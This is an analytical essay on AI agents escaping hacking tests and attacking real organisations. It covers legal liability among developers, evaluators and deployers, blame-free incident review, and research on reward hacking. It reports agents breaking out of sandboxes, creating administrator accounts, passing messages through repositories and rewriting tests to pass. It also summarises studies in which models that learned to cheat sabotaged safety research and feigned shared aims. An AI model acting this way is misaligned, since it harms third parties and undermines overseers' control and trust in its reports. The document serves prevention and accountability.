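Most of these attacks resemble reward hacking in the broad sense. AISI says its agents acted as they did to complete the task. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their exercises, though in some cases the models tried to stop. But Opus 4.7 seems to have mistaken the real company for part of the exercise, so its attack came partly from misunderstanding the rules. Anthropic is also unsure whether the malicious package was an intended solution. If it was, Mythos 5 used the intended solution, but on the real internet.

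It is harder to show that a flawed reward in training caused the attacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis and describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations, while the same model before this training and several public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such attacks, but the models in the incidents were trained differently.

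Anthropic later investigated the origin of one contributing habit, the tendency to explain away evidence that a target is real. It found no single cause in training, and the habit did not become more common as training went on. This weakens the hypothesis that flawed rewards produced the habit, but they could still have produced the models' willingness to do harm for the sake of a task.

| Incident | Fault in the set-up | Time to detection | Reward hacking |
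|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | Open connection, and no working way to abandon the task | About seven months | Suspected |
| Anthropic, from April | Open connection, and in one case a real company's name | Up to about three months | Suspected |
| Meta | Open connection | Unknown | Suspected at most |
| AISI, July | Connection deliberately open, and errors in some prompts | Three days | Unintended routes shown, link to training only suspected |

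### What the authors of a test owe

Like a developer, an evaluator that runs a hacking test owes outsiders reasonable care. It can also be liable for an assurance it gives. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corporation* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried a magazine's seal of approval. A California court let her sue the magazine's publisher because it had vouched for the shoes, although it had neither made nor sold them. In the vaccine case, the clinics would have a weaker claim against the evaluator than the logistics company would, because only the company relied on the evaluator's assurance.

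An agent is more likely to try forbidden methods when it cannot complete its task by permitted ones, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. In several of the AISI runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI has since added checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before a run that each challenge can be solved in principle.

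These checks are sensible but not enough on their own. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to succeed. A task can also become impossible halfway through, as it did when Opus 4.6 cut off its own target. The most informative hacking tests may use software that nobody has broken into yet, so test designers can't know whether a solution exists.

An evaluator may want to include an impossible task. Anthropic now includes one in its pre-release tests to see whether a model will go outside its limits. Forbidding such tests would be wrong, because they reveal behaviour that a deployer needs to know about. But the people who write the tests should tell those who run them which tasks lack a known solution, and those who run them should isolate those tasks more strictly.

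The agent also needs a way to give up. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended. Irregular had built the environment, but Anthropic was responsible for the failed command because it controlled the misconfigured software.

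Clear instructions are another easy precaution, and Anthropic tested their effect by replaying parts of the incidents with changes. At some points, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company about 69 percent of the time, but a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier. Its original run lasted almost 1,900 steps, so an instruction given at the start might have had little effect by the end.

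An evaluator's duty therefore goes beyond writing a good prompt. Anthropic also asks evaluators to cut off internet access by default, check that it is off before every test, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitor each run as it happens. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person would have had time to respond to an alarm.

### Deployers who change the system

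The logistics company used the coding agent as the developer supplied it. Its only fault was not checking enough, and how serious that was depends on what the developer had told the company. The company would bear more of the responsibility if it had changed the system.

Suppose a company deploying a coding agent writes its own grader. The agent attempts each repair many times, and a program installs one of the versions that pass the tests. On a hard repair, 1 percent of attempts succeed honestly and 5 percent pass by rewriting a test. Five in six passing attempts are then cheats, so a 5 percent rate of cheating becomes an 83 percent chance of installing a cheat. Nobody has retrained the agent, but the company chose a selection rule that favours cheating.

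If the company retrained the agent with its own reward, it became a developer for that part of the system. Evaluating the agent before and after retraining could show how much the retraining increased cheating. If the agent rewrote tests in 2 percent of hard repairs before and 10 percent afterwards, the retraining accounts for four-fifths of the cheating. The original developer could still be at fault for the other fifth, or for selling the system without disclosing that it easily learns to cheat.

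When a deployer switches off a safeguard, the tendency to cheat still comes from the developer's training, but the deployer has removed something that would have stopped the cheating. The deployer should bear a large share of the responsibility if it ignored a clear warning, and a smaller share if the developer presented the safeguard as an optional feature that slows the agent down. A developer that authorises the change is also responsible for that decision. Anthropic, for example, had its models tested without the usual filters, and says those filters would have blocked the attacks it disclosed in July.

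The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, providers must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

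These high-risk duties don't apply yet, and an ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside them anyway. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on the model. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Few deployers would reach that threshold, although a little retraining with a bad reward can teach a model to cheat. The act sets no comparable duties for private testing firms such as Irregular.

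### When the evaluator cannot pay

Suppose a jury divides the $1,000,000 loss 60/30/10 among the developer, evaluator and deployer, but the evaluator is bankrupt. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, so the clinics receive $700,000 and lose the rest. Under *joint and several liability*, the clinics can collect the full amount from any party at fault. If the developer or deployer pays it, that party can then claim the other's share, but can't recover the bankrupt evaluator's.

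| Rule | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Clinics bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $600,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, clinics collect from the developer | $900,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, clinics collect from the deployer | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, with the missing share divided 6 to 1 | $857,143 | $142,857 | $0 |

Joint and several liability protects the clinics, who did nothing wrong, but it can make the deployer pay four times its share. Some states would avoid this by dividing the missing $300,000 in proportion to fault. Texas generally imposes joint and several liability only on a party with more than 50 percent of the fault. There, the clinics could collect everything from the developer but no more than $100,000 from the deployer. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as spoiled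 goods.

Joint and several liability gives a developer a reason to ask a testing firm for proof of insurance, whereas under several liability the developer loses nothing by hiring a firm that could never pay for an accident. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) reports that Irregular has raised $80 million from investors. If the firm still had that money, it could cover a loss like the clinics' many times over, but not the losses from a serious attack on a hospital network or a bank.

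### Contracts that move the loss

The parties can also agree beforehand who will pay. In an *indemnity clause*, one party promises to cover another's losses. If the logistics company's licence obliges it to indemnify the developer for all claims arising from its use of the agent, the developer can recover its $600,000 from the company. Under several liability, the logistics company would then bear $700,000, although the jury assigned it only 10 percent of the fault.

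The clinics didn't sign the licence, so they can still collect from the developer. American courts also tend to interpret indemnity clauses narrowly, and often require clear wording before a company can pass on the cost of its own carelessness. Even when an indemnity is enforceable, the developer can recover only what the party that gave it is able to pay. Contracts often cap liability too. If the evaluator's contract limits its liability to repaying a $50,000 fee, the developer may recover no more than that from the evaluator, whatever share of the fault the jury assigned.

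A clause that puts the whole loss on the deployer removes much of the developer's reason to fix the reward. Making the developer bear the loss can strengthen that reason. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, cite Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. They suggest such a promise could commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement, because it would have to pay for the failures.

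### A model of operator liability

De Chiara and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether the law should hold the developer or the operator (here, the deployer) liable for harm to others. An AI system advises the operator on whether to take a safe action or a risky one. The advice is either reliable, and so correct, or unreliable, and so no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check the advice, but a check catches only some errors. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the operator can't see how much the developer has invested.

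A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Releasing an update earns the deployer *V* = $20,000, but a faulty update causes *H* = $100,000 of harm to others. Half of all updates are faulty, so *q* = 0.5, and the AI is reliable 80 percent of the time. It then approves 40 percent of updates reliably and another 10 percent by chance, so the probability *u* that an approval is unreliable is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A check costs $1,000 and catches an unreliable approval with probability *m* = 0.6. If the deployer is liable, checking saves it on average

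u × m × (qH − V) = 0.2 × 0.6 × ($50,000 − $20,000) = $3,600.

A liable deployer therefore checks. If only the developer is liable and the deployer doesn't care about its reputation, checking can only cost the deployer money, because it might have to cancel a profitable release. But a developer that isn't liable has no reason to make its system more reliable. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making deployers liable is worthwhile only if checking is essential and liability gets them to do it. If the AI is reliable 96 percent of the time, *u* falls to 0.04 and the saving to $720, so even a liable deployer stops checking, and making the developer liable is better.

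A possible compromise is to make the developer liable unless the operator failed in a duty to supervise. This would leave few situations in which making the operator liable works better, but courts would need good evidence of whether the operator had actually supervised the system.

The model describes random errors, but reward hacking isn't random. An agent that rewrites tests always reports success. If all the unreliable results in the example were approvals, an approval would be unreliable one time in three, and checking would save $6,000. But the agent may also hide the changes. If checks caught only 5 percent of the rewritten tests, the saving would drop to $500 and the deployer would stop checking, even though it was liable. Making deployers liable for reward hacking therefore works best if developers have to give them tools that reveal it, such as a list of every test the agent has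 changed.

### Recording who chose the reward

All three ways of dividing responsibility depend on knowing who decided what. In 2022 Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed *Reward Reports*, documents that would record the design choices behind a system trained by reinforcement learning. A report would describe the goal, the reward and how designers measure it, the people the system affects, and known ways it could fail. The system's owners would update the report as they changed the system or learned how it behaved in use, and log the changes. The proposal includes examples for a film recommender, a game-playing program and a traffic controller.

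In the vaccine case, an entry might name the engineer who made passing tests the main reward, explain why, and record the date when somebody first saw an agent rewrite a test. The clinics could then show that the developer knew about the flaw. If the logistics company had retrained the agent, its own entries would show who set each reward. A report would help less with a flaw that nobody had noticed, and a company could fill one in too vaguely for it to be useful.

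No leading developer appears to publish Reward Reports for its language models. The closest equivalent may be an internal process at Anthropic. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. Reviewers had to recertify each repaired environment before it could return to training, and rewards and environments now have to meet an agreed specification.

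Each of Anthropic's training environments has an owner, so the company should be able to trace a flawed reward to a team. Its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. This suggests that a useful record should show who dismissed a warning and why, as well as who chose the reward. Outsiders cannot see these internal records, so deployers still depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

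### Whether passing an audit should reduce liability

A developer might argue that it owes less because an independent auditor approved its system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a strong version of this idea, a draft of the bill SB 813 that gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if an approved private body had certified the model. If that immunity had covered the developer in the vaccine case, the clinics could have lost their claim against the party most at fault. Because the evaluator was bankrupt, they would then have recovered only $100,000 under several liability.

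The legislature dropped the immunity from SB 813 before the governor signed it on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers don't have to undergo an audit, and failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself make them liable. The state has until 1 January 2028 to set up the scheme, so it will be some time before a defendant can rely on such an audit.

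An audit should count for less the more often careless developers pass it. Suppose half of all developers are careful and 90 percent of those pass an audit. If 60 percent of careless developers also pass, passing raises the probability that a developer is careful only from 50 to 60 percent. If 10 percent of careless developers pass, the probability rises to 90 percent. Granting immunity to developers that pass would treat both audits alike and encourage developers to look for the more lenient auditor. SB 813 forbids designated auditors to accept payment that depends on their findings, but lets the companies they assess pay them.

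Even without immunity, developers would have some reason to pay for a demanding audit, because the enacted rule lets a jury treat a rigorous audit as evidence of reasonable care. The rule also lets the plaintiff show what the auditor left out. SB 813 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and such an audit might not cover a reward at all. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as serious as that of Mythos 5, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. In the vaccine case, the evaluator's report would be weak evidence of care, because it covered only faults that the agent could fix.

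## How a blame-free incident review works

A blame-free incident review looks for the conditions that produced an incident and does not punish people for honest mistakes. Its purpose is to prevent further harm, while courts and contracts determine who pays for harm already done. Prevention requires a detailed account of what happened, and the people who can give one often have the most to lose by talking. They have less reason to hide honest mistakes if they won't be punished for them.

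### Honest mistakes and reckless ones

The practice began largely in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. US authorities then created a national reporting scheme. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. The regulator waives its usual penalty for people who promptly report their own violations, but not for deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

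The British psychologist James Reason set out the theory behind this approach in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that disasters usually happen when several weaknesses combine, from a slip at the controls to a management decision made years earlier. He wanted a "just culture", in which staff trust that they can report mistakes and also know which conduct the organisation will not tolerate. He opposed a complete ban on blame because a few unsafe acts are so bad that colleagues would find it unjust to excuse them.

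David Marx, an American safety consultant, later separated plain error from "at-risk behaviour", meaning a shortcut whose danger the person no longer notices, and from recklessness. His scheme fits the invented hospital case, in which agents made appointments disappear:

| What happened | Type of conduct | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The project lead read that agents were deleting appointments and kept the grader | Reckless | Sanction |
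| The team never read its training records | At-risk | Coach the team and find out why nobody expected it to read them |
| A careful team met a trick nobody had seen before | No fault | Support the team and warn other developers |

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, doubts that there is an objective line between error and recklessness. In *Just Culture* (2007), he points out that somebody has to draw it, usually after learning the outcome. He prefers to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. In later work, he also asks who was hurt, what they need and who has to provide it. After the July intrusion, for example, Hugging Face needed an exact list of what the agents had taken, which a disciplinary hearing would not have produced.

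Software engineers adopted the idea for website failures. In 2012 John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described "blameless postmortems", in which the engineers whose actions contributed to a failure explain, without fear of punishment, what they did, expected and assumed. Google's published guide to running large computer systems helped spread the practice.

### Whether protected staff report more

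In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to reveal the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information act. By 1998 it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory but barred the authorities from prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. It also made breaking the guarantee of confidentiality an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

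Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003) gives the results of the system's first two years. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, and about 24 percent of them concerned air traffic control occurrences, which had previously gone unreported. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have strayed onto a runway in use, and the authority and the companies concerned acted on them.

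Dutch air traffic controllers reported fewer incidents after three of them were prosecuted. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines jet at Amsterdam had to abandon its take-off in poor visibility because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. A court found the three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon reports that controllers then filed 50 percent fewer incident reports. If the prosecution caused the drop, the prospect of a trial can deter people from reporting even when no penalty follows.

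These figures have several weaknesses. Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so nobody can tell how much of the increase each one caused. The earlier fall in Danish reports is more informative, because confidentiality had failed while reporting was still voluntary. All the figures come from before-and-after comparisons, mostly by organisations that favoured protection, and they count reports, not accidents. A study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that safety had improved in every respect except reporting and data sharing, according to FlightGlobal. Safety can therefore improve without more reports, at least for a while, though Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on a lack of legal protection.

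Staff also have to believe that they will be protected. Paylor (2007), in *Safety Culture*, quotes a senior official who praised the US aviation regulator's strong safety culture, and a representative of its controllers' union who said that the regulator "actually practices a blame and punishment culture".

The Danish scheme covers only occurrences that did not end in an accident or an official "incident". A similar rule for AI developers would protect an engineer who reported the forbidden internet access of May 2026, but not necessarily one who had contributed to the break-in. This emphasis seems right, because reports of near misses arrive while there is still time to act.

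### Preserving records and building the timeline

Reviewers first have to preserve the evidence, including transcripts, alerts, staff messages, the exact version of the grader and the model itself. This can conflict with stopping the harm. OpenAI did both on 5 July by taking its package store, Artifactory, offline and keeping its contents. On 20 July its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Responders have to make such changes quickly, so they need a routine for copying a system before they clean it.

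A locked model is of limited use as evidence. Wijk and colleagues report that even OpenAI's researchers could no longer run the main research model. Reviewers who want to reproduce the incident need supervised access to such a model on machines with no network connection.

Other evidence was lost by accident when an agent's container, its isolated workspace, reset itself and recent activity vanished from the transcript. The transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended, but not the time of each action. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed those times and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could supply exact times. Before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had held administrator access that might have let them alter it. The researchers found no successful alteration but could not rule one out.

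A useful timeline records what each person knew at each moment alongside what the agents were doing. If it leaves out what people knew, reviewers are more prone to hindsight bias. OpenAI's published table of key events lists mostly the agents' actions. It skips from 26 June to 29 June, omitting the on-call decision of 27 June, which OpenAI describes elsewhere in its technical report. The omission is understandable in a list of technical events, but a review of human decisions has to include such entries.

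### Testing the grader and repeating the incident

To establish what a grader pays for, reviewers can feed it different kinds of answer and record the scores. For the July test, the results would look like this:

| Answer | What agents expected | What the grader would have done |
|---|---|---|
| A flag captured by the intended method | Pass | Pass |
| A flag computed without breaking into the target | Fail | Pass |
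| A truthful report that the task is impossible, with no flag | Fail | Fail |

The last row matters most because an honest agent given an impossible task could not pass. The second row shows why reviewers should also find out what the agents believed about the grader. The July scores came from tests and were not used to train the agents, so reviewers have to repeat the exercise with the graders used in training.

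Reviewers can then rerun the incident with the flaw corrected. One kind of rerun keeps the trained model and changes the situation, for example by swapping an impossible task for a solvable one. This takes little compute and can show what triggered the behaviour. To find out whether a reward taught the behaviour, reviewers have to train again from a version of the model that had not yet been trained with the flawed grader.

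In the earlier example, agents broke out in 20 percent of runs after the flawed training and in 5 percent after the corrected training. About 75 test runs of each model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But identical training can produce different models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a model in the same way, partly on answers written as if by Hitler, and then gave each copy the same prompt. The copies claimed to be Hitler anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of the time.

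Reviewers therefore need to train several models with each grader. Suppose they train two with the flawed grader and two with the corrected one, and both models from the flawed grader misbehave more than either of the others. There are six possible pairs among four models, so this would happen by chance one time in six even if the grader made no difference. With four models of each kind, there are 70 possible groups of four, so the flawed grader would produce the four worst models by chance only one time in 70. Training a developer's largest model eight times may be too expensive, but reviewers could repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model.

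The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes similar methods. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff, search the training data for similar incidents, and remove parts of that data to see what changes. It also wants them to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

### Searching other tasks for the same flaw

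If one task is flawed, others probably are too. After the intrusion, OpenAI searched millions of past runs and found other cheats, including the agent that copied the hidden software library.

The underlying flaw was that an agent could write files into the place that held the reference answer. Reviewers should check every task for that flaw rather than search only for more copied libraries. This includes tasks where no agent has exploited it yet, because transcripts reveal only the flaws that agents have already used.

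Reviewers also need to know how many cases their search misses. They can plant known cases among the records and count how many the search finds. If it finds 16 of 20, it catches about 80 percent, so finding 96 real cases would suggest a true total of about 120. The estimate will be too low if real cases are harder to spot than planted ones.

### The on-call decision of 27 June

After the network scan of 27 June, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the ExploitGym run. Reviewers can judge this advice with Reason's *substitution test*, which he took from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston. They ask whether a competent colleague in the same position, with the same information, would have done the same. If so, punishing the person achieves little, since a replacement would probably make the same choice.

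| Fact | Did the on-call staff know it on 27 June? |
|---|---|
| The scan came from agents taking a hacking test | Yes |
| The agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | Yes |
| Another team had seen forbidden internet access in late May | Not public |
| Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before | Apparently not, since responders found the signs on 5 July |
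| Cheating had risen during training | No, OpenAI discovered this after the intrusion |

In the staff's favour, a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a network scan may have looked like ordinary test traffic. But they had also recognised that the agents were getting into the network through Artifactory, which meant that the isolation had partly failed. A cautious colleague might have cut the agents off from Artifactory or woken somebody senior. Nobody outside OpenAI can complete the test, because several facts are missing:

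- what the written rules said about stopping a run, if there were any
- who had the authority to stop it, since OpenAI says only that the on-call staff "advised"
- how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless
- what a stopped run would have cost, and whether anyone had got into trouble for stopping one
- whether staff could restrict the agents without ending the test
- what the on-call staff told the next shift and their managers

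With those facts, reviewers could run the substitution test. They could give 20 experienced responders from elsewhere the same information, hidden among several unrelated alerts, without revealing the outcome. If 15 of them let the run continue, the decision was probably ordinary, though that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 51 to 91 percent of all responders doing the same. If only three did, the reviewers would need to find out what was different about this shift.

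A decision that most people would make can still be a bad one. The tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* lost his case over sailing without radios, although most of the industry did the same. If nearly every responder would have let the agents continue, the individuals pass the substitution test, but the organisation has a dangerous custom to change.

The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about it on 5 and 6 July. The record already supports this finding, whatever the test would show. A review should establish where the information was lost.

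The review should also examine what the company rewarded its staff for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one alert in 50 is serious, stopping a run costs $20,000, and letting a serious case continue costs $5 million. Never stopping would cost the company an average of $100,000 per alert, compared with $20,000 for stopping, so it should want staff to stop every time. But an engineer who does so will be wrong 49 times out of 50, and colleagues will notice the lost work each time. A company that praises finished tests and complains about false alarms is rewarding the wrong choice, much as a flawed grader does. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff were under such pressure.

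### Giving each fix an owner

When one of its most severe alerts fires, OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This also protects engineers, who no longer have to justify each pause personally. OpenAI says it will specify which teams must respond to an incident and who may decide to stop a run or isolate a system.

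Other parts of its plan are harder to check. OpenAI promises to reduce behaviour that exploits weak graders, for example, but gives no figure that would count as success. A review could end with entries such as these:

| Fix | Owner | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run unless staff can rule out danger in 30 minutes | Head of incident response | Share of surprise drills in which staff pause in time |
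| Pass on unexplained agent behaviour at every change of shift | On-call manager | Share of test messages that reach the leaders |
| Stop rewarding forbidden access | Head of the team that builds training tasks | Rate of forbidden access on new tasks, including broken ones |

People can game these measures too. If the company judged responders by how many alerts they closed within 30 minutes, it would encourage them to dismiss alerts without looking.

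### When the setup rewarded the behaviour

Most incident reviews start from an obvious failure, such as an engine that stopped or a website that went down, but a rewarded hack looks like a success. The agent that copied the hidden library got a good score, so average scores could have improved while the problem grew. Reviewers of trained systems therefore have to examine the best results as well as the worst, especially sudden jumps in score and passes on tasks they believe are impossible.

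OpenAI found that training had rewarded conduct similar to the agents' behavior in the intrusion, but headlines called the agents "rogue", which suggests that they broke away from their training. The word also makes it easy to blame the model alone, although deleting a model leaves the flawed tasks in place for its successor.

Correcting the grader but keeping the model is also a mistake, because the model has already learned to cheat. Further training with the corrected grader discourages a cheat only when the model tries it and scores badly. If the new tasks all have honest solutions and working tools, the model may never try it, and the habit can survive until the model is given a broken task after deployment. Experiments also suggest that a model that learns to cheat can learn much more than the cheat itself.

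### How reward hacking spreads into other misconduct

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through training on invented documents. One cheat was to end the program before any test could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where the cheats worked.

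Once the model had learned to cheat, the researchers tested it in unrelated situations. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage safety research. Nobody had rewarded any of this directly. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, ordinary safety training, in which the model earns reward for answers that people prefer, removed the misconduct from chat-like tests. But up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, so a developer that checked only conversations would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

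The researchers got better results from a stranger remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, in which they added a sentence to the training instructions saying that the hack was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the spread into other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. For example, a model that would misbehave in 20 percent of tests without the sentence would misbehave in 2 to 5 percent with it. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act against people's wishes generally, while a model with permission learns only to do something it was allowed to do. Anthropic said it had begun to use the method in training Claude.

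Follow-up studies in 2026 gave mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat when the instructions described the cheats, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. In the four runs they considered most affected, it averaged between 4.0 and 6.4 percent across the tests. One small model reached 12.8 percent after training on invented documents, mainly because it framed a colleague in 65 percent of runs of one test. Instructing models to hack produced the most misconduct on average, which seems to contradict Anthropic. But Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

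Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both the spread from cheating to other misconduct and the remedy in another open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained models on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that rewarded cheating, and the models that learned to hack eventually did so almost every time. In one test of misconduct, the model was placed in a trading firm that would expand its AI programme if one more human trader broke the law, and the model could invent the violation. Giving models permission to cheat during training kept misconduct about as low as in models that had never learned to cheat.

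Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission beforehand. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended that view when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. It had misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four rounds of training, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five rounds for the others. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor measure of whether a fix has worked.

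Even permission given at the right time may hide some misconduct instead of removing it. In *Countdown-Code*, two small models cheated nearly always when a sentence in their instructions hinted at the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that sentence. This helps a deployer who never uses such a sentence, but it shows that the habit can depend on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made the lies acceptable. The model later misbehaved on other subjects in 11.6 percent of answers when the same instruction appeared, but in none when a similar-looking instruction asked for obvious or correct answers. They trained the model on fixed examples instead of by reinforcement learning, so the effect may be weaker in training like Anthropic's.

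Researchers tried to repair a model that had learned to write insecure code by training it further on 10,000 helpful and honest answers. The model then gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but some reappeared when the prompt asked for the answer in the form of computer code.

A review should test a repaired model in conditions that resemble the original flaw. After the July intrusion, that would mean broken tools, missing files, impossible tasks and signs of other agents. Where the developer can afford it, returning to a version from before the flawed training is safer than trying to train the cheating away. Giving a model permission to cheat is more useful as a precaution for the next round of training, since no developer can find every flawed task in advance. However, a model that has permission may learn to cheat sooner.

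### Whether blame-free review excuses everyone

A sceptic could say that if every bad decision had an understandable cause, nobody has to answer for anything, and the company can call the harm a "system failure". OpenAI's managers might gain the most from a rule against blame, because they designed the system in which the on-call staff worked.

Just culture answers part of this objection. It protects people who make honest mistakes, but not those who commit sabotage, act recklessly or destroy evidence. The Danish law protects people from prosecution based on their own reports and makes failure to report an offence, but airlines must still operate safely. A developer can likewise promise not to punish engineers for what they disclose and still owe the victims compensation and the public an explanation.

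The complaint about managers is harder to answer, because the promise of protection can extend to them too. An engineer on a night shift has minutes to decide and no control over the rules. An executive who sets a launch date, or decides how many people will check the training tasks, has weeks to decide and can ask for more information. The substitution test, which asks whether a comparable colleague would have made the same decision, can apply to both, but the executive's colleague would have had time to ask what the grader rewarded. A review that examines only the engineer's decision shields the people who had more time and control. Reviewers should trace each decision back to whoever set its budget, deadline and incentives.

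A review also weakens later excuses. Before it, a team may not have known that its grader rewarded break-ins. Afterwards, the flaw is on record and someone has been assigned to repair it by a set date. If that person leaves it alone and agents break out again, the failure resembles that of the project lead in the hospital case, who read the engineer's report and kept the grader.

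## Independent investigation, disclosure and legal exposure

An engineer who let a dangerous test continue may be the only person who can explain why. If she tells reviewers that she saw alerts that agents had reached the internet and thought little of them, the developer learns that its staff treat such alerts as routine. But lawyers for a company harmed by the agents could use the same admission to show that the developer knew of the danger. The developer could keep the review secret, but then nobody outside could check whether it had found and fixed the real cause.

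In a post published with its technical report on 26 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the report itself, it wrote "could have". "Should have" is much more useful to a plaintiff because it comes close to conceding that a reasonable developer would have acted sooner, and courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference.

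### How the United States investigates air accidents

American air accident investigators have dealt with this conflict for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Its five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot issue fines or enforce its recommendations.

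Separating the investigator from the regulator matters because the regulator may be part of the cause. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and for failing to act on earlier recommendations (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

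The board can also compel people to give evidence. In January 2023 an American Airlines jet crossed a runway at New York's JFK airport while another airliner was taking off. The crew refused to let investigators record their interviews, so the board subpoenaed the pilots, giving them seven days to respond, as Walsh reports in *NTSB Subpoenas American Crew Involved in Near-Collision at JFK*. Their testimony mattered more than usual because the cockpit voice recorders had already overwritten the relevant audio. The board has since recommended recorders that keep at least 25 hours.

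Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report on an accident in a lawsuit for damages. That report contains the board's conclusions about the cause. The board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports separately, and courts can admit those. Investigators may testify about what they found but not about what they think caused the accident. Suppose a bolt breaks and an engine fails. A passenger's lawyer can show the jury the investigators' measurements of the bolt and the airline's maintenance records. But the lawyer has to hire an expert to say that poor maintenance broke the bolt, even if the board has reached that conclusion.

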